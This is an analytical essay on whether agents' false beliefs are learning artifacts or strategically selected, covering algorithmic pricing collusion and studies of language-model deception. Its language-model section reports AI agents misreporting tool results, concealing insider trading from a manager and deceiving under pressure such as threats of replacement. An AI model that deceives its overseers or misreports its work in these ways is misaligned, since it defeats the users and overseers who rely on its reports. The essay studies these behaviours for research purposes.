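Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* explains how spurious collusion can sustain itself. In its simplest game, two players each have \$2 and can pay it into a pool, which is multiplied by $g$ and split equally. With $g = 1.8$, each gets \$3.60 if both pay in and \$2 if neither does. If only one pays in, that player gets \$1.80 and the other \$3.80. Keeping the money therefore earns 20 cents more whatever the other player does.

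Banchio and Mantegazza let two memoryless Q-learning programs play this game, with 10 per cent of choices made at random. The programs cooperated most of the time, in a repeating cycle:

1. While both pay in, occasional experiments show each program that keeping the money earns more.
2. One program switches to keeping its money. The other now loses by paying in, so it soon switches too.
3. Both earn only \$2, and their estimates for keeping the money fall quickly because they do it in almost every round.
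4. Their estimates for paying in hardly change, because they seldom try it. These estimates still reflect the rounds in which both paid in, so both programs soon go back to paying in.

In a continuous-time approximation of this process, the programs end up valuing the two actions equally, even though one always earns 20 cents more. The cooperative outcome exists only if the share of random choices is below

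$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

which is two thirds for $g = 1.8$. A change of estimator also removes the error. If a program divides each update by the probability with which it chose the action, rare actions get larger updates and the program learns about both actions at the same average speed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such a program learns to keep its money. This result fits the definition of an artifact closely, since neither the game nor the possible responses of the other player have changed.

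Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, traced a related failure in a pricing game with ten prices from 0.1 to 1, no production costs, no memory and a discount factor of 0.95. While the programs were still pricing mostly at random, their estimates of every price's long-run value rose to about 6.5. If a seller then undercuts to 0.2 and wins the whole market, it earns 0.2 per period, which is worth only $0.2/(1-0.95) = 4$ even if it lasts forever. Winning therefore lowers the estimate for 0.2, and the seller soon abandons that price. With estimates inflated to 6.5, a seller keeps a price only if it earns more than $0.05 \times 6.5 = 0.325$ per period. This requires a price above 0.325 if the seller wins the whole market, or above 0.65 if two sellers share it. If both happen to land on 0.7, each earns 0.35 per period, worth 7, so they stay there once exploration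 has faded.

The 6.5 is too high partly because the rival later stops pricing at random. Against a rival that always priced at random, the best price would be 0.5, worth 5.5 in total. The rest of the excess is probably overestimation bias. Xu and Zhao tested the explanation by raising the lowest price the sellers could charge. Once this minimum passed about 0.33, the programs settled on prices close to it, consistent with the predicted threshold of 0.325.

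Xu and Zhao also prove that if the programs never stop exploring, only the lowest price remains in the long run as exploration becomes rarer. They conclude that high prices result from insufficient learning. But their proof covers only programs without memory, so it doesn't rule out learned punishment in the 2020 study's programs.

### Retraining one program alone

Another version of the first test gives one program more data while its rival's strategy stays fixed. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) proposes this as a way to detect collusion. If a program keeps its price high because it correctly predicts that its rival would punish a price cut, and its strategy is already the best reply to its rival's, retraining should not find a more profitable one. In the paper's simulations, programs that had colluded learned more profitable strategies when retrained this way, while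 programs that had priced competitively did not change their behaviour.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most that such retraining could achieve. When the rival's strategy is held fixed, each program faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, which a computer can solve exactly. A single-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of their pairs, much as in the 2020 study. But the best long-run plan, which takes the rival's reactions into account, earned on average 17.5 per cent more than the program's learned strategy. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more.

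These figures conflict with the original study. In about half of the runs in its main experiment, both programs were playing a best reply at the prices they actually reached. The programs' average loss in that experiment was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one-step improvements, in which a program changes its price once and then returns to its old strategy. They also trained their programs differently, running every pair for two million steps and regularly restarting the market from random prices. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the possible gain fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to show how common accurate beliefs would be under the original conditions.

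If the 17.5 per cent figure is right, the programs are wrong about some alternatives to their current prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the programs have correct beliefs about the prices they charge but never test their beliefs about the rest. Retaliation does make a brief price cut unprofitable, but a program that had learned more would still find a profitable way to leave the high price.

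### Changing the competitor

Removing both programs' memory is a version of the second test, because a program that can't remember a price cut can't punish it. In the 2020 study, memoryless programs earned only slightly more than the competitive profit, which seemed to show that the high prices depended on punishment.

Xu and Zhao object that the memoryless programs in that study also had a discount factor of zero. In a market with a competitive price of 0.1, they removed memory but kept the discount factor at 0.95, and average prices stayed above 0.69 for all but the highest learning rates. With a discount factor of zero, the average never rose above 0.20. The 1.07 in the 2023 note may have a similar explanation. Removing memory makes punishment impossible, but it also makes learning easier by shrinking each program's table from 3,375 estimates to 15.

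*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) keeps the learning rule fixed and changes when the competing programs update their prices. In most simulations, both programs update at the same moment. In this paper, each program updates at its own random times, and the probability $q$ that the second program updates whenever the first one does is varied. Memoryless programs priced well above the competitive level when they always updated together, but barely above it when $q$ was zero. Once both programs have cut their prices, they can return to higher prices only by raising them together, because a program that raises its price alone loses money and lowers it again.

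An experimenter who used only the simple version of the second test would mistake this error for a strategic one, because the high prices disappear when the competitor's behaviour changes. But these programs can't observe or respond to each other's beliefs, or even to each other's prices. The error is an artifact that depends on the timing of the competitor's moves.

Conjeaud and colleagues also tested programs with memory. Programs that could see the rival's current price kept prices high and punished cuts, even when the two never moved at the same time. When programs could see only the rival's average price since their own last update, high prices and punishment both largely disappeared at low values of $q$. This is better evidence for strategy, because a program has to see a price cut to punish it. But each setting had only ten runs, and less precise information also makes it harder to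 learn what a price will earn.

Another way to change the competitor is to pair programs that trained separately. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with learning switched off. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, they found that prices averaged 0.67 between training partners but 0.13 between programs that had trained separately. In the 2020 study, which left learning on, profit gains fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered as the new partners learned. The programs therefore don't have a general rule for punishing undercutting, but they could still have learned a scheme that works only with a particular partner.

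Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired the frozen programs with a scripted seller that starts at a high price and switches permanently to the competitive price after any price cut by its rival. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it. Because the programs had not been trained against this seller and could no longer learn, the result shows how poorly their strategies transfer to a new opponent. Testing whether they would learn not to undercut it would require a new training run.

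### Changing the value of future profits

Punishment works only if a seller cares about future profits, so lowering the discount factor is a natural version of the third test. In the 2020 study, the programs captured more than 80 per cent of the possible extra profit at a discount factor of 0.95 but only 16 per cent at 0.35. About 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from rounding to the nearest available price. The drop matches the prediction for strategic punishment, which can't support the monopoly price in this market when the discount factor is below about 0.4.

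But the discount factor is also part of the learning rule, and raising it inflates the estimates. Xu and Zhao found that prices rose with the discount factor even among memoryless programs. So an artifact can produce the same result that the strategic account predicts.

Comparing programs with and without memory at each discount factor helps to separate learning failure from strategy. If punishment supports the high prices, memory should raise prices most when the discount factor is high. Xu and Zhao found instead that memory raised prices when the discount factor was below 0.65 and lowered them when it was above. They caution that memory also leads to price cycles and makes learning harder, which could hide some of the effect of punishment. A cleaner test would change the profit at stake in a punishment without changing the discount factor in the learning rule.

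### When a firm chooses the algorithm

Collusion doesn't require a false belief. Suppose a seller in the 2020 market faces a rival that charges the monopoly price until someone undercuts it, and the competitive price forever after. Cooperating earns 0.3375 per period, which is worth $0.3375/0.05 = 6.75$ at a discount factor of 0.95. The most profitable undercut earns 0.41 in the first period and 0.223 in each later one, for a discounted total of 4.65. A program that estimated both values perfectly would keep its price high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that such a punishment rule fits into the same 225-state table that the learning programs use. If competition favoured such a program, it would be selecting a strategy, and the program's beliefs would still be accurate.

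By contrast, the players with the shared pool wrongly value the two actions equally, and both earn more as a result. In Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation, each averages about \$3.51 per round, compared with about \$2.10 if both mostly keep their money. The error is still an ordinary artifact, because no step in the training compares programs that have it with programs that don't, so nothing selects it for this benefit.

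A firm could supply the missing step when it chooses its software. Suppose its competitor uses the ordinary program, and the firm compares that program with the corrected one, which gives rare actions larger updates. If the firm also picks the ordinary program, both firms average about \$3.51. If it picks the corrected one, that program learns to keep its money, the competitor's program learns the same, and both firms end up with about \$2.10. A firm that keeps the more profitable program would therefore keep the one with the error. This comparison is an inference from Banchio and Mantegazza's results, and it leaves out the short period in which the corrected program earns \$3.80 because the competitor is still paying in.

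The error would then be an artifact kept by selection. The competitor would respond only because its own rewards fall. A yoked control, which replays a recording of the competitor's moves, would remove the error's advantage. The corrected program would then earn 20 cents more than the uncorrected one in every round in which they acted differently, and the firm would choose it.

Several economists have considered the firm's choice of pricing program, though not as a test of beliefs. The 2020 study suggests analysing a game in which firms strategically choose their programs' learning rates, exploration speeds and starting estimates. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that a firm might adopt Q-learning because it makes coordination easier and raises profits. Banchio and Mantegazza also cite a model by Joseph Harrington in which a software company designs its pricing program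 to favour high prices so that the company can charge more for the licence.

Selection could also favor algorithms that don't make the error. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that make gross mistakes. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Abada and others in which more advanced algorithms outperform Q-learning without colluding.

Slow learning is another obstacle, which den Boer and colleagues have raised against the claims of collusion in general. At the midpoint of the settings in the 2020 study, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is more than 19 months at one price change per minute. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* considers Q-learning too slow to learn in a real market, which suggests that firms would train their programs in simulation first. But programs that trained separately lost most of their extra profit when they competed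 with each other. A firm that tried such a program for a few weeks would see little of the benefit that is supposed to make it keep the error.

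## Applying the tests to language-model agents

An experimenter can look up what a pricing program expects to earn from each price, but has to infer a language model's beliefs from its answers, bets or internal activations. A false sentence from a language model can also have several causes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack good information and be completing a familiar pattern. It may have seen mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or the claim may serve an aim the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. The model could also be playing a character who believes in the supplement.

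A language model may state a falsehood because it is mistaken, lying or playing a role. Only a mistake suggests that the model believes what it said. The three tests are about beliefs, so the experimenter has to separate mistakes from lies and roles before applying them.

### Three levels of deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labeling a case as strategic deception requires making claims about the model's beliefs and goals. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They conclude that researchers don't yet have enough cases they can label with confidence to check deception detectors.

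Deception can be divided into three levels, adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators passively, because it can't stop looking like a stick. An opossum that plays dead shows conditioned deception, a fixed response to a trigger. A model fine-tuned (given further training) to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice probably belongs at this level too. Tactical deception is an act chosen for its effect on another's mind, as when a poker player bluffs but would have folded against an opponent who was sure to call.

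An observer has to change what the target believes to tell conditioned deception from tactical deception. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. Observers can usually work back from an animal's actions to its beliefs by assuming some basic motives, such as hunger or fear. But they know neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

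These levels describe how an agent produces a misleading act, so they don't settle whether selection kept a false belief. The stick insect's camouflage evolved because predators respond to it, even though the insect plans nothing. Similarly, training could keep a model's false belief because of how others respond to it, even if the model never reasons about anyone's mind.

### Prompts and roles that may change a belief

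The MASK benchmark compares a model's pressured and neutral answers on the assumption that the model believes the same thing in both settings. Smith and colleagues found a case where that assumption seems to fail. They used a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to tell Google's model Gemini that it was a different model called Qwen. Gemini then kept claiming to be Qwen unless they presented convincing evidence or used contrived prompts that resembled attempts to break its safeguards.

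Smith and colleagues think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than just giving it instructions to obey. Their evidence is that when the prompt told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the role as soon as the user said it could stop role-playing. If they are right, the claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake. It was also an artifact, because false information in the prompt caused it regardless of who was listening.

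Models may also not believe a scenario that the experimenter intends as real. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent whose facility has been breached, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked directly, larger and newer models generally found most of MASK's prompts implausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Treating the scenarios as fiction could therefore explain some of the lower honesty that the MASK study found in larger models.

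In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for changes inside the models. They had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, and collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. They used probes to place the model's internal representation of each statement on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

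A system prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B adopt every identity, but it changed the internal representations little. The effect of further training depended on the kind of training:

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | False claims defended when challenged | False claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
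| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of a character, then trains it on its own reflections in that role. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The last row covers a different set of false statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so its 0.28 is only roughly comparable with the other values.

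Ordinary role-play therefore seems to change mainly what a model reports, while deeper training can change what it represents as true. The Qwen case may differ because the false identity was plausible. Smith and colleagues didn't get the same effect with fictional characters or political figures.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. Probe scores also only weakly predicted whether the model would defend a statement, with a correlation of 0.21. The first test changes the data or the estimator, and an experimenter who does this by changing a model's training has to check that the probe still works. The training that produced emergent misalignment also changed how the model represented truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each retrained model.

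### Beliefs that vary between conversations

A language model's belief can also shift when the surrounding information changes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well beliefs withstand such changes, using 12 models and three subjects: city locations, medical indications and word definitions. In 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, among beliefs with the same probability, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them. If an experimenter adds an incentive to a prompt and the belief moves, the extra text may therefore have caused the change, regardless of the payoff it describes.

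The model's own reasoning adds more variation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so one conversation is only one sample.

Before concluding that a model's belief has changed, an experimenter should check that the model held one, because sometimes the belief doesn't exist until someone asks about it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two models to choose secretly from ten options and to reply only that they had done so. When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten. But the text before the question and each model's internal state were the same in every run, so no run could have contained its own secret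 choice. When he wrote a choice into the conversation before asking, the models gave it about 99.9 per cent of the probability.

### Changing incentives while the facts stay fixed

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks for language-model agents. The two tasks in each pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one gives routine instructions and the other adds pressure (such as a threat of replacement), an incentive, an opportunity to escape checks, or a conflict between goals. One example tests whether an agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reports that the file doesn't exist. A separate model judged whether each agent had misrepresented the facts, and it agreed with human judges in 97 per cent of 100 sampled cases.

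Deception rose for all nine models in all three kinds of task. The averages below follow from the published rates for each model:

| Task | Average, neutral | Average, induced | Lowest induced rate | Highest induced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 9.8% | 51.3% | 27.1% (GLM 5.3-Flash) | 80.6% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% | 10.7% (GLM 5.3-Flash) | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
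| Long projects | 31.3% | 87.0% | 47.8% (GPT 5.6-Sol) | 99.6% (Grok 4.5) |

*DECEPEVAL* measures agents' reports and actions, not their beliefs. Xu and colleagues inferred what an agent knew from the facts in front of it. An agent that has just read an error message probably doesn't believe that the download worked, but in long projects, some of the false reports under neutral instructions may come from agents losing track of the facts. To test belief, researchers could ask the agent for a probability in a separate session, or offer it a bet that nobody in the scenario could see.

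Stronger inducements didn't always produce more deception. Xu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7 per cent of cases when given only an incentive. Adding pressure, conflict and opportunity reduced deception to 19.3 per cent and raised refusals from 24.2 to 57.0 per cent. Many of the model's responses contained safety warnings, so it may have recognised the attempt to manipulate it. This complicates the third test, because a model can react to how suspicious an offer looks as well as to its value.

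In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) varied how much the user would lose by being honest. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's work, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between \$1,000 and \$100,000. The model has to recommend either honesty or silence. They tested Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 models of several sizes, along with Gemini 3 Flash.

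When the models answered without reasoning first, they favoured honesty in about 80 per cent of cases, and the probability of honesty tended to fall as honesty meant a larger loss. Reasoning first made them more likely to recommend honesty, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect, though not in Gemini 3 Flash. The arguments in the reasoning don't fully explain this. Another model read the reasoning up to the point where it revealed the decision and tried to predict the recommendation. It was right about 97 per cent of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only about 53 per cent of the time when it was deceptive, which is close to chance. Deceptive recommendations also flipped more easily when Yuan and colleagues reworded the question or ran it again. The researchers suggest that reasoning moves a model away from unstable deceptive answers towards more stable honest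 ones.

This experiment measures the model's advice, not its beliefs about facts or its reports of them. The facts of the dilemma are never in doubt, and the money belongs to a character in the story.

Shkolnikov came closer to changing the other agent. He used a scenario in which a trading program called Alpha has acted on inside information and must report to its manager, Amy. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, so hiding it can't mislead her. With no money at stake in the answer, the preference for hiding the tip was stronger when Amy didn't know about it than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points in Qwen 3.6 27B. The differences were 59 and 25 points for positively worded questions, but only 8 points and 1 point for negatively worded ones. Shkolnikov also varied the payoff, but his checks suggested that the models hadn't registered it reliably,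 so those results are hard to interpret. The experiment measures which report a model prefers, since the prompt states that Alpha received the tip.

Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs while varying the stakes. In some of their prompts, missing a real case was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so a model that minimises expected loss should act once the probability passes 33, 20, 10 or 5 per cent. They plotted the thresholds of three models. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to these values, while the thresholds of weaker models also shifted with the wording. The earlier finding that one inferred belief predicts a capable model's answers covered these prompts too. We would expect this if the stakes changed the model's decision but not its belief. However, these payoffs were not strategic, because no other agent responded to what the model believed.

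### Which tests researchers have run

Researchers have run only the first test on a language model's beliefs, and only in part. Sturgeon and colleagues changed the training data and measured the effect on internal representations of truth. But they were trying to create false beliefs, and didn't check whether an existing one would shrink with more data or a different learning method.

No published experiment appears to have run the second or third test on a language model's beliefs. Shkolnikov changed what a fictional recipient knew, but measured preferred reports rather than beliefs. Xu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues changed incentives, but measured reports, actions and advice. Most of these experiments also changed only the prompt, so they can't show which beliefs training would have kept, as with the frozen guard.

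### A worked case: why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute confident falsehoods partly to statistics and partly to scoring. The statistical part concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained to predict that text should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of the share never seen.

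Some tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average, so it scores better than admitting ignorance whenever $p$ is above zero.

Neither part requires a false belief. A model that has never seen a person's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability. If it has to name one, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, although its estimate is as good as its evidence allows. The scoring then rewards it for naming a date, whether or not it believes the answer. Some errors do involve false beliefs, such as those of a model too simple for its task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't choose the right pronoun when the clue comes earlier in the sentence.

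In the first test, the experimenter would add text that repeats the rare birthdays. The language model should then give fewer wrong birthdays, but more text would not fix the two-word model, which would need replacing. If the scoring stayed the same, the language model should still guess on questions it couldn't answer, so fewer errors would not show that the scoring was harmless.

The second test depends on whether a grader counts as another agent. Under the definition used here, an answer key is part of the environment rather than an agent, because it gives the same mark to the same answer whatever the model believes and doesn't adapt as models learn. He and Libgober's result then implies that a model with accurate beliefs that guesses whenever that raises its expected score should score at least as well as one with false beliefs. A yoked control wouldn't help, because replaying another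 model's marks would break the link between answers and scores and leave nothing to learn.

False confidence could still raise the score of a model that doesn't guess freely. Suppose other training has taught a model to answer only when it is more than 50 per cent confident. On a question where its best answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, it declines and scores 0. A copy that wrongly puts the chance at 60 per cent answers and averages 0.3 points. Selection by test score would favour the overconfident copy, though its error would help even without an audience. If both copies were free to guess, the overconfident one would lose its advantage.

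A human rater is closer to being another agent, because people may respond to signs of confidence. To test this, an experimenter could train one group of models on ratings of their original answers and another on ratings of the same answers rewritten in a uniform tone. If only the first group became overconfident in its private estimates, the raters' response to tone would be a likely cause. A customer fits the definition of another agent even more clearly if they try several models, remember which seemed confident and choose among them.

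For the third test, Kalai and colleagues have already proposed a suitable change in payoffs. They would tell the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen confidence level. Answering then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident.

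An experimenter could train copies of a model under different penalties for wrong answers, then use bets that don't affect the training score to measure each copy's estimate of its chance of being right. If the copies differed only in how often they answered, the scoring would have changed their reports. The scoring would have changed their beliefs if the copies trained without a penalty also overrated their chances of being right. With a fixed answer key, even a change in beliefs would not be strategic, because the penalty is an ordinary payoff. In the example above, a 1-point penalty would lower the overconfident copy's average score from 0.3 to −0.4, and selection would disfavor it with no other agent involved.

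Training after the text-prediction stage may affect a model's confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report in which the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before this training and less closely afterwards. But the training changed many things at once, so the chart can't show whether scoring was responsible.

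## Does pressure for capability produce accurate beliefs?

A common argument about advanced AI implies that distorted beliefs should disappear as systems improve. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can perform well on many different goals only if it has an accurate model of the world.
2. Training keeps whatever performs well.
3. So highly capable agents will have accurate beliefs.

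In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that questions about what the environment is like have something close to a single answer, and that even a simple training process pushes systems toward it. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and gradient descent (the repeated adjustment of a network's parameters to reduce its errors) corrects whatever produced them. But he thinks nothing comparable corrects a system's goals, so training could produce an agent that understands the world well and wants the wrong things.

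*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) similarly suggests that as neural networks grow and learn from more tasks and data, their internal representations converge on a statistical model of the reality that generates the data. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that task diversity is the main driver of this convergence.

The argument relies on both learning, which corrects failed predictions, and selection, which discards agents that choose badly. Varied goals make selection more demanding, because an error that helps with one goal will often hurt with others, while an accurate model is useful for all of them. The conclusion applies only to highly capable agents with many goals, so a false belief in a weak or narrow program does not count against it.

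### A proof that general agents need accurate models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of the first premise. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and $P$ is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one", and the depth $n$ is the largest number of steps in any goal it must handle. The failure rate $\delta$ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.6.

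If an agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth $n$, an observer who sees only its choices can work out an estimate $\hat P$ of the true probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0$, the fraction is $0.5/50 = 0.01$, so the error is at most 0.1. Other cases are:

| True probability $P$ | Depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
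|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0 | 0.0063 |

Richens and colleagues stress that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals, as the third row illustrates.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.6. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most $k$ times in 25 pulls, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than $k$ times. (Each pull counts as two steps and the button press as one, which gives a depth of 51.) An agent that knows the probability presses blue when $k$ is 14 or less and red when $k$ is 15 or more, because 15 is the median number of openings. An observer who sees the switch at 15 estimates the probability as 15/25, or 0.6.

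An agent that believed the probability was 0.4 would switch at 10 instead. The door opens 10 times or fewer in only 3 per cent of cases, so at $k = 10$ this agent would choose a 3 per cent chance of success over a 97 per cent chance. A false belief about the door therefore makes the agent fail badly at goals that depend on the door.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. At every level of training the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average.

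These agents had explicit models, though, which they learned from the random steps and used to plan. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but it doesn't test whether pressure to perform would create an accurate model in an agent that wasn't built around one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, but with a weaker guarantee. In the worked case, the largest possible error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18, and the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons always gets at least half of the best available chance, whatever it believes about the door, so its belief can't be inferred from its choices.

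Cifuentes also covers agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. The result still holds, but partly because the goals in the proof are unusual. With no time limit, an agent can do as well as possible by pressing the right button and then moving at random, so only the first choice requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities. If every state looked the same, it wouldn't need them at all.

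### What the theorem leaves open

The last row of the table concerns an event that happens once in 1,000 tries. The error bound is more than six times the event's probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and stay within the bound. The bound would fall to a tenth of the probability only if the agent could handle goals about 200,000 steps deep. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent has accurate beliefs about rare accidents.

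The theorem also gives no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent put no limit on $P$, even if the agent is optimal. Suppose every available action has the same chance of opening the door at the next step. Then no action is better than another, so an agent that puts the chance at 0.9 does as well as one that puts it at 0.1.

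Many trained agents have only one long-term objective. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that a policy optimal for a single reward doesn't contain full information about its environment. The Atari agents and pricing programs described earlier each learned from a single reward, so their false beliefs don't contradict the theorem.

It is also doubtful that any real agent meets the theorem's standard on all goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than optimal and decides only from its current state and goal, then for any allowed failure rate below 1, it falls below the standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, which requires a trusted figure for each transition's true probability. Their guarantee covers only the transitions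 on which the agent performs well, and they note that an agent can often succeed with a completely wrong model of parts of the environment that don't matter to its tasks.

In one test, Lu and colleagues put an agent in a 625-state maze. The agent planned near-optimal routes to a key and a door in places where its knowledge had passed the check. When they asked it to fetch a pen and write on paper in places where its knowledge had failed the check, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

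Watching an agent for longer may not reveal such gaps. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has three actions, and its model predicts that all three lead to a bad state. The agent takes the first action, which does lead to a bad state. The model is exactly right about everything the agent experiences, even if another action would have led to a reward. The same problem occurs in Q-learning, where an agent that underrates an action stops trying it.

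Agreement between different models does not prove that they are accurate either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that networks may converge on statistical patterns in their observations without recovering the structure of reality, and that some of the apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations. Several language models could all agree on the same mistake if it is common in their training text.

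Even when the theorem applies, it covers only the information that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show how the agent uses this information, or what the agent knows in a deeper sense. The theorem also doesn't constrain what the agent says, so an agent could choose the right button every time and still tell a user that the door never opens.

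The procedure may nevertheless help measure distortions. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. An experimenter could then compare the recovered probabilities with how often the events occur.

Finally, the theorem assumes that $P$ is fixed, but that assumption fails where strategic selection would operate. In the guard's game, the chance of an attack depends on whether rivals recognise a guard that will fight. An accurate guard and a mistaken one therefore face different attack rates, and the theorem doesn't compare agents whose beliefs change the environment they have to predict.

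### Errors that performance cannot remove

Selection by performance removes an artifact only if the artifact leads to worse choices. Suppose an agent overestimates every action in a state by 5. The highest-valued action is the same as before, and the same is true for any amount $c(s)$ that depends only on the state:

$$\arg\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + c(s)\big] = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Softmax choices don't change either, because they depend only on the differences between values. Unequal errors can also be harmless if they are small. If the best action is worth 1 point more than the next best, the agent will still choose it as long as every estimate is less than 0.5 points from the true value. Developers who compare scores can't tell an agent with errors like these from an accurate one.

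Learning from prediction errors can reduce some overestimates. In Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95, adding 5 to every value raises each target by at most 4.75, so the extra amount shrinks by at least 5 per cent each time all the values catch up with their targets. This supports the version of the argument in MIRI's essay, which relies on failed predictions. But an overestimate can persist if the learning rule reproduces it at every update, as in the roulette example.

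An error that doesn't change any choices can still cause harm if people use the estimate for another purpose. For example, a developer might read the guard's estimate of its future score to decide whether it needs help. If the estimate is 5 too high, the developer may not provide help the guard needs, even though it is already choosing as well as it can. The guard's good past performance gave the developer no reason to trust the estimate.

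### Distortions that stronger selection can spread

When others respond favourably to a false belief, more pressure for performance can make the belief more common. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 guards are mistaken. If rivals recognise all 20 and respond favourably to them, those guards perform best. If developers then keep the top 50 guards, the mistaken share rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If they keep only the top 10, every remaining guard is mistaken.

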